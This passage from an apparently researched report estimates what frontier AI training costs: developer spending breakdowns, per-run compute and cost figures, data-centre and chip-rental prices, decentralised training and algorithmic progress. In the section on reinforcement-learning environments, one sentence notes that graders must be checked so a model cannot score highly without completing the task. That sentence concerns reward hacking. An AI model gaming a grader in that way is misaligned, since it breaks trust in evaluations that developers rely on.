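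The share is also an imperfect test. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader on both experiments and final runs has the same share as the leader, even though it has saved a great deal. The two Chinese companies spent far less than OpenAI on R&D compute outside final runs, about $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai, against $4.5 billion at OpenAI. Some of that difference may come from copying, and some from building less capable models. Separating the two would require comparing what a leader and a follower spent to reach the same capability.

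Published methods don't remove the need for skilled engineering either. DeepSeek described how it trained V3 so cheaply, but Interconnects judged that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. A less skilled group could know which design works and still spend months getting it to run efficiently on thousands of chips.

A developer can save a lot on experiments and still pay more than the price of the run. A follower that needed half as much exploratory compute as MiniMax would still pay about $54 million for computing to produce its $20 million run.

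### Staff, data and practice environments

Epoch AI breaks down total spending at three developers: MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. They also don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
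|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| **Total spending** | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

A group that built a model only for its own use could avoid most of the cost of serving users, which isn't part of development. Staff costs are harder to avoid. For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents, though these figures include pay for sales and administrative staff. At MiniMax's ratios, a group doing the $20 million run would spend $88 million on compute, including the run itself, and $30 million on staff, for a total of $118 million. At Z.ai's ratios, the total would be $227 million.

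OpenAI's audited accounts support a similar calculation. Zitron reports R&D expenses of $7.81 billion in 2024, including staff. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute and would leave $2.8 billion for everything else. Final runs would then account for only about 6% of R&D spending, so the total was about 16 times the cost of those runs. Few small groups would need research on OpenAI's scale, so 16 is best read as the multiplier for a leading developer.

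More recent figures from Anthropic show that costs other than computing remain large. The company's operating expenses from July to September 2026 were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that nearly $10 billion of this was for compute and infrastructure, and another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. That leaves about $5.5 billion for staff, sales, data and other costs.

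*OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reports that stock payments to employees were among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown counts such payments as spending, although no cash leaves the company. A group without valuable shares would have to pay that part of its employees' compensation in cash or find people who will work for less.

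Public accounts contain much less information about data costs. Text from the open web costs little to collect, but developers also pay for licences, for experts who write and grade answers, and sometimes for legal claims. The largest known sum is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books used in training, which BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* describes as the largest in US history. That is more than a third of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. But the settlement compensates for past copying, so it is a poor guide to what a comparable collection of books would cost to buy.

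Reinforcement learning also needs environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a grader. For a programming task, this might be a copy of a project with a known fault, the tools to edit and run the code, and tests that pass only once the fault is gone. Someone has to build each environment and check that a model can't earn a high score without completing the task. Developers need many environments because a model trained on only a few kinds of task may not improve at others.

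None of the three companies' figures list environments separately, but the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai show the most they could have spent on buying them. Any data and environments bought from outside suppliers would fall under "other", which came to $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai. Those sums also cover marketing, rent and professional fees, so the companies spent less than that on data and environments. The cost of environments they built themselves is already in the figures for staff and R&D compute.

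## What the frontier costs now and how fast the price rises

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, all of them active, so training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP under the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. That would take about 3.3 million chip-hours on Nvidia's V100, a leading chip of the time, at an assumed 21% utilisation. The run would cost about $5 million at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour.

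OpenAI did not publish such details for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that the training run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or roughly 57 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost at $40 million. Renting the chips would have cost about $80 million, if it cost twice the amortised figure, as it usually does.

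| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | $80 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | $390 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | $0.5 billion to $2 billion |

Only the GPT-3 compute figure comes from its developer's own numbers. The GPT-4.5 row uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price, and assumes 35% utilisation. The last two rows need more explanation.

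### Grok 4

xAI has not published the compute or cost of Grok 4. Epoch AI started from what is known about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. The result was 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days.

Epoch AI priced those hours in two ways, with a rental price of about $2 an hour and with the amortised method. Both put the cost of the run at $490 million. This is a little surprising, because rental estimates are usually about twice as high as amortised ones. Perhaps H100 rents had fallen close to what the chips cost their owners.

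Epoch AI estimated electricity use by multiplying the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 for other equipment, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum. Over 246 million GPU-hours, this comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours. At Epoch's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power cost $25 million to $62 million, a small part of the total.

The compute estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is harder to reconcile with the chip-hours. Together they imply a utilisation of

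5 × 10^26 ÷ (246 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 57%.

DeepSeek's skilled engineers reached 39% on V3 by the same measure. If part of Grok 4's run was reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, its pre-training efficiency must have been above 57%.

Epoch AI's cost analysis does not discuss this, but it does warn that both the FLOP and the chip-hours rest largely on xAI's public statements, which "are often vague". The number format is a likely explanation. The H100s that xAI used are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the run achieved 29% of the 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. But either the FLOP estimate or the chip-hour estimate may be wrong. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, 246 million chip-hours would yield only 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 401 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million.

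### The models of 2026

The most specific public figure for the compute used to train Claude Mythos 5 is an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, inferred from hardware. A large model is spread over several racks of chips, and every token it generates has to pass through all of them. Using more racks slows the model down, so a developer that wants a reasonable speed has to limit the model's size. For the Nvidia racks of 2026, the limit is roughly 20 trillion parameters. The estimate assumes about 10 trillion because the compute available for training also limits the size.

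If one parameter in eight is active, such a model uses about 1.3 trillion parameters for each token. Published experiments on sparse models suggest that a developer gets the most from its compute with about 120 training tokens per active parameter, or about 160 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × active parameters × tokens gives roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Every step is an assumption, and Anthropic has confirmed none of them. The token count is nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The link to Mythos 5 is also a guess, and the model's price is only weak evidence for it. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice the price of its earlier Opus 4.6. The higher price could mean that the model has up to twice as many active parameters, but it could equally reflect a higher profit margin.

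At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would take about a billion H100-hours and cost $2.1 billion. Newer chips would lower the cost because they do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical improvement of about 30% a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would bring the cost down to $1.2 billion, and chips three years newer to just under $1 billion. Training with 8-bit numbers could, at best, halve the cost again.

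Anthropic's spending implies that the training run for its first Mythos-class model cost about $1 billion or less, unless the company gave an unusually large share of its budget to one model. The model was in use months before its public release, so Anthropic probably paid for most of the pre-training in 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of that, as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, they cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion. A $2.1 billion run would have taken half of the 2025 R&D compute, and more than a quarter of the total even if Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first quarter of 2026 were added.

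No outsider has published a comparable estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If its 100,000 GPUs were as fast as H100s and ran at 35% utilisation, they would have performed 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. If they were Blackwell chips, the next generation, they would have been about 2.5 times as fast and performed 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Those 120 days on Blackwell chips would cost about $860 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The training run was OpenAI's largest, so it presumably lasted at least a month, which is about how long GPT-4.5's run would have taken on the same chips.

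It is therefore unclear whether anyone has passed 10^27 FLOP. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. If the Mythos 5 estimate is right, one happened a year earlier than he expected. GPT-6 Astra would have passed 10^27 FLOP only if its run lasted more than about 130 days or used many more than 100,000 chips.

### Growth rates and the billion-dollar forecast

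Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Growth across the models in the table is near the bottom of that range. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, which is a little over fourfold a year.

Growth since then looks slower. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about twice the Mythos 5 estimate. Outsiders may have missed a larger run, since developers disclose so little. But growth did pause in 2025, when developers found they could improve their models more cheaply through post-training. Transformer reports that post-training has since become so expensive that large pre-training runs may again be attractive.

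Costs rise more slowly than compute. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year for models up to 2024. The table shows a similar rate, with the cost rising about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 2.5-fold a year.

The gap exists because a dollar buys more operations each year. On the figures above, 10^18 FLOP cost about $16 for GPT-3 and $1 for Grok 4. Most of this sixteenfold fall came from better chips, since a dollar of rent bought about six times as much peak speed on an H100 in 2025 as on a V100 in 2020. The rest came from the rise in utilisation from 21% to 57%, part of which probably reflects the switch to 8-bit numbers. Developers can't repeat that gain for long, and costs will follow compute more closely once they have moved to the shortest number formats that work for training.

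Cottier and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by the amortised method, and 2.4-fold growth a year from March 2023 would bring that to $1 billion in late 2026.

Costs have so far run slightly ahead of the trend, which implied about $310 million for July 2025. Epoch AI's amortised estimate for Grok 4 was $490 million. If costs had kept growing from there at the trend rate, they would have reached $1 billion by about May 2026. Mythos 5 may have cost that much, and GPT-6 Astra may have come close. But no developer has confirmed a billion-dollar run, and the margins of error are wide enough that the first might not have happened yet. The forecast has held up well either way, because it was that costs would reach $1 billion by 2027.

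### What Anthropic spends in total

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives much firmer figures for frontier spending, though they cover the whole company rather than any single model. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That cost has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI is still the larger spender for 2026 as a whole, with about $50 billion committed to compute, according to Epoch AI.

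The third-quarter and nine-month costs below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The second-quarter cost comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The first-quarter cost is the nine-month total minus the second- and third-quarter costs.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
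|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Investors had to pay for most of its training then, but sales now cover its whole compute bill, including training new models.

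The rise in the third quarter partly reflects higher prices. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of the bill went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If short-term compute cost twice as much, for example, the same capacity under multi-year contracts would have cost $7.4 billion instead of $9.9 billion.

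Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and for part of a second site. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour, twice what ordinary customers paid in October. The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers part of the second site. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price.

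Anthropic has not published how much of its 2026 compute spending goes to serving customers. In 2025, serving cost $2.7 billion, or 40% of its compute spending, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. That share has probably risen since, because revenue has grown faster than compute spending.

Revenue allows a rough estimate of how the bill divides between serving and research and training. In 2025, Anthropic spent 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving. At that rate, serving would have cost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the entire bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen. One outside guess is that Anthropic keeps about 70% of what it charges for tokens after paying for the compute to produce them. Serving would then have cost $5.1 billion, just over half of the total, leaving $4.8 billion for research and training. That remainder would be $6.5 billion if serving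 cost 20 cents per dollar of revenue, and $2.2 billion if it cost 45 cents.

Anthropic is spending about $19 billion a year on R&D compute, by the middle estimate. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, when it was the clear leader in spending. For a company that wants to stay at the frontier, this annual spending is more relevant than the roughly $1 billion cost of a single training run, and it has risen at least as fast.

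### Whether the rise can continue

Anthropic has already committed to spending more. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, Rijo reports. Forlini's article gives $542 billion to $567 billion because it describes the first version of the filing, from a week earlier, which did not state the full sum. About half of the money is due before 2031, and $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of September 2026, according to Sacra. That $69.8 billion is 1.8 times the third quarter's annual rate of spending, but continued fourfold growth would require about $158 billion.

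Anthropic can afford the first year. Revenue at the third quarter's rate would come to $68 billion, almost exactly the amount due, and Nolan reports that the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Paying for later years depends on future sales, and customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

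Lenders have so far been willing to take that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a company created to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can have the equipment sold if Anthropic stops paying.

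Broadcom, which sells the systems, also promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, which is most of the loan. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt, but charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no Broadcom guarantee and is repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. The evidence comes from a single company during a boom, but it is strong for the next year or two because the partners in the TPU deal plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of such systems by 2028, and this first deal covered little more than one.

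The supply of chips is a more serious limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They have expanded faster than the industry by taking a growing share of it. In Epoch's illustration, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

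On more recent figures, that point would come sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total supply grew at that rate, the same two companies would reach 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

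A developer's largest run can't grow faster than its stock of chips for long either. You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for customers and experiments. He thought a model a hundred times larger every two years was unrealistic, since capacity would have to grow tenfold each year, but that one every three years might be feasible, with nearly fivefold annual growth. Training data may run short as well. The analysis behind the Mythos 5 estimate projects that the largest runs of 2028 will need about four and a half times as much text as developers will have, so they would have to reuse it. It forecasts that compute will grow nearly fourfold a year until 2028 and only about 2.2-fold a year from then until 2031.

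The price of a frontier run would rise quickly even if growth in compute slowed markedly. Suppose the largest run of 2026 cost $1 billion and chips keep providing 30% more compute per dollar each year. If the compute used grows fourfold a year, a frontier run will cost about $9.5 billion in 2028. If growth drops immediately to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip production is growing, the run will still cost about $3.7 billion.

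## The chips and data centres behind a run

These prices cover only the time a training run uses the chips. Someone must first buy the chips and build a data centre to power and cool them, which costs much more. A group without that money can rent chips, but then it depends on what is available and on what terms.

### How many chips, for how long

Dividing a run's FLOP by the number that one chip performs during the run gives the number of chips. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips by comparing their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers. Suppose a developer wanted to perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the outside estimate for Claude Mythos 5, in 90 days at 35% utilisation. It would need

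1.3 × 10^27 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 480,000 H100-equivalents,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, would need about 3,700. Both figures use the H100's 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, half as many chips would do.

Ninety days is a realistic length for a training run, close to that of GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest data centre, could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 days. Together, those runs would take about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so by the end of 2025 one site could have handled a run as large as the one estimated for Mythos 5.

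Few organisations have access to that much capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, 600,000. A three-month run on 480,000 H100-equivalents would have used 40% of Anthropic's capacity.

### Why a run cannot take several years

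A group with fewer chips could train for longer, but lengthening a run stops being worthwhile after a year or so, because the developer fixes the model's design at the start and methods keep improving. With 30,000 H100-equivalents, the Mythos 5 run would take four years. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* lists longer runs among three ways developers have scaled up compute.

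Suppose better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves each year, and a group with a fixed cluster wants the best model it can have in three years. If it starts now, it gets three years of computing with today's methods, worth 3 units. If it waits two years and trains for one, it gets a third of the computing with methods nine times as good, worth 9 units. If it trains for only the last three months, it gets about 5 units. The best training run in this example lasts about 11 months. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, it would last about 17 months.

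A developer can adopt some improvements during a run, such as better data, so the best length in practice may be somewhat longer. But a four-year run would still be a poor use of the chips, and the group couldn't use them for experiments during it. If the compute used in the largest frontier runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would also be 39 times higher by the time the run finished.

### What a data centre costs

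A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. The gigawatt refers to the maximum power of the computing equipment. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the yearly running cost, at the price and usage Epoch AI assumes.

To compare the up-front costs with the running costs, Epoch spreads the up-front costs over the life of the equipment and adds a return for investors. The total cost of ownership is then $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60%. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

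Other estimates of the up-front cost are fairly close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost at about $50 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, implies a little over $30 billion.

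The $38 billion estimate assumes servers with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell-generation chip. Each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and, with its share of the other computing equipment, draws about 2,090 watts. A gigawatt therefore powers about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $31,000 each. The table scales these figures down in proportion. The rent is for 90 days at October's transaction price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

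| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost to build | Owner's cost for 90 days | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 3 megawatts | $120 million | $6 million | $22 million |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 31 megawatts | $1.2 billion | $64 million | $220 million |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 480,000 | 400 megawatts | $15 billion | $830 million | $2.9 billion |

A 90-day training run costs the equipment's owner about one-eighteenth of what the equipment cost to build, so an $830 million run requires about $15 billion of equipment to be in place first.

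The owner's cost is also low only if the chips stay busy all year. A group that built the smallest cluster in the table, used it for 90 days and left it idle for the rest of the year would pay about $26 million for that year, more than the rent.

A small cluster probably costs more per chip than a proportional share of a gigawatt site. The group could avoid some construction by leasing space in an existing building and buying only the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost. Building in another country saves less. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China. The $4 million difference is about a tenth of the total cost of $38 million per megawatt.

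A group without a strong customer or guarantor would find it difficult to borrow the money. Most banks still know little about the business and want an investment-grade company to rent the chips or guarantee the deal, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan*. Nvidia has begun to ease this problem for some buyers. In July 2026 it offered AI cloud companies a revenue-sharing and credit-support scheme that gives start-ups access to chips they couldn't afford before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*).

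### Renting chips

Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud providers, which had to raise most of the capital. But their contracts are very different from those a small group can get.

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months mostly use leftover capacity. Smaller AI laboratories usually sign for one to three years. The leading laboratories take four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, sometimes more. A 100-megawatt contract provides about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. The Mythos 5 run would therefore need about four such contracts.

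The number of chips a newcomer can rent at once depends on the market. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to get even 64 H100s. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Large providers preferred contracts of at least a year, and some smaller laboratories agreed to pay more than 20% in advance.

A one-year minimum rental makes a short training run much more expensive. A group that needed 3,700 H100s for only 90 days would still have to pay for a full year, about $76 million at March's price of $2.35 per chip-hour. It could do the same run of 10^25 FLOP on about 920 chips over the whole year for $19 million. A year is also not far from the best run length in the earlier example.

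Cape Fear Advisors compare what customers pay for contracts of different lengths. The last column assumes that each megawatt powers GB200 chips.

| Commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Price per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million | $3.80 |
| Three years | More than $20 million | More than $1.90 |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $0.90 to $1.80 |

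Some of the difference probably reflects when the parties signed and which chips they chose. Long contracts are not always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 some companies were so anxious to secure chips that they signed long contracts at more than the short-term rate.

A five-year contract can have the lowest hourly rate but still be the most expensive way to do one run. At the prices in the table, the three megawatts needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $30 million for 90 days, while a five-year contract would commit the group to between $150 million and $290 million. For the Mythos 5 run, 90 days would cost $3.9 billion, and a five-year contract would commit the group to between $19 billion and $37 billion.

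### How rental prices moved

The hourly price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024 and $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Blackwell chips became available. Short-term prices rose too. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks them, says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices for all the main Nvidia chips fell in 2025 and began rising in January 2026.

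SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and newly funded laboratories. Supply also tightened as memory prices jumped, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put late-November rental prices at $9.52 an hour for the B200, another Blackwell chip, and $10.85 for the B300. If the B200 equals 2.5 H100s, as the GB200 does, it cost about $3.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than an H100 cost in October, even at the median advertised price.

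The shortage now shows signs of easing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic has handed chips back. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups are quietly looking for others to take over capacity they have rented. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, writes that one of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month and that prices for multi-year rentals are falling.

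Such sublets could suit a small group because they may be available for shorter periods than the large providers prefer to offer. But the evidence comes mostly from brokers, and the H100's price was still rising in the last week of November.

### Whether hardware is still getting cheaper

Memory is the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to the processor, rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If the errors in the cost estimates all pushed the share in the same direction, the later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent about $52 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

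Memory's share can rise without computing becoming more expensive. In Bernstein's breakdown, memory makers receive only 3–4% of what a buyer pays for a working data centre, or about $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. If all their prices rose fivefold, as the contract price of one common type of server memory did in the year to early 2026, the data centre would cost 12–16% more. That increase is substantial, but better chips could offset it within a year if compute per dollar kept improving at its historical rate of about 30% a year.

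Chips are still improving. In a study of 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Judging by Epoch's data-centre models, computing also seems to have become cheaper for owners. An earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with H100s put the total cost of ownership at $10.8 million per megawatt per year. Since a megawatt powers about 690 H100s, each cost its owner about $1.80 an hour. The gigawatt site with GB200s costs $0.80 per H100-equivalent-hour, less than half as much. Part of the drop comes from the larger site and updated prices rather than better chips.

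Renting computing power became more expensive in 2026. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. It would have cost $14 million at the one-year price in October 2025 and $22 million at the transaction price a year later. The two prices come from different indexes, but the cost clearly rose. At the historical rate of improvement, it would have fallen to about $10 million.

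The gap between owners' costs and rents gives cloud companies a strong reason to build more, which should eventually bring rents down, though how soon depends on chip production. The same four companies took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor) in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that capacity for making the most advanced processors is likely to become a tighter limit over the next few years because Nvidia's next generation of chips will need a newer manufacturing process.

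### Training over the internet

Some companies train models without one large cluster by combining many smaller ones, or even home computers, over the internet. The largest public pre-training runs of this kind used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP as of December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). They include the runs for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and Nous Research's Consilience 40B.

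Renting H100s for runs of that size would cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. The real cost was probably higher, because scattered machines lose time exchanging results. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Even the largest of these runs used only about 1/800 of the compute used for Grok 4 and 1/2,000 of the estimate for Mythos 5.

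Epoch finds that the largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest active network Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data centre. At that speed, Templar would complete 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a little less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training.

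It is doubtful that such networks can attract enough machines to keep growing at this rate. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, as much as GPT-4's training run but only about a sixtieth of the Mythos 5 estimate. Networks that pay their participants can attract much more hardware. Bitcoin's is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt. Bitcoin machines can't train models, though, so a training network would have to raise the money for its own hardware.

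Scattered machines also train a model less efficiently, because they save bandwidth by working separately for many steps before combining their results. The loss grows with the number of sites. In published experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch extends that trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that such a network would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

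Epoch expects decentralised training networks to grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold in the coming years but not to reach the frontier this decade. Prime Intellect itself used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a later and larger post-training project.

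## How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A group that can't pay for a frontier training run can wait until the same result costs less. The cost falls because hardware gets cheaper and because of algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the low estimate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 4, and the high estimate by a factor of about 3,600.

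### Two meanings of algorithmic progress

For a group that follows others, the relevant rate is catch-up algorithmic progress: the yearly fall in the least compute with which anyone reaches a capability already shown by others. Suppose the first model at some level took C₁ FLOP, and the most economical model at that level t years later took C₂. The yearly rate is then

(C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/t).

If the least compute falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in 18 months, the rate is about 4.6-fold a year.

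Researchers use the same term for progress at the frontier, meaning the share of leading developers' improvement that comes from better methods rather than more compute. This share is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have worked with today's compute, and nobody has funded the experiments to find out. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from existing models.

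Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed the estimates in 2026, describes two ways of making them. One is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. This needs little theory, but each line is usually based on a handful of models. The other is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date, using data from every available model. This uses more of the data, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

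### The first measurements

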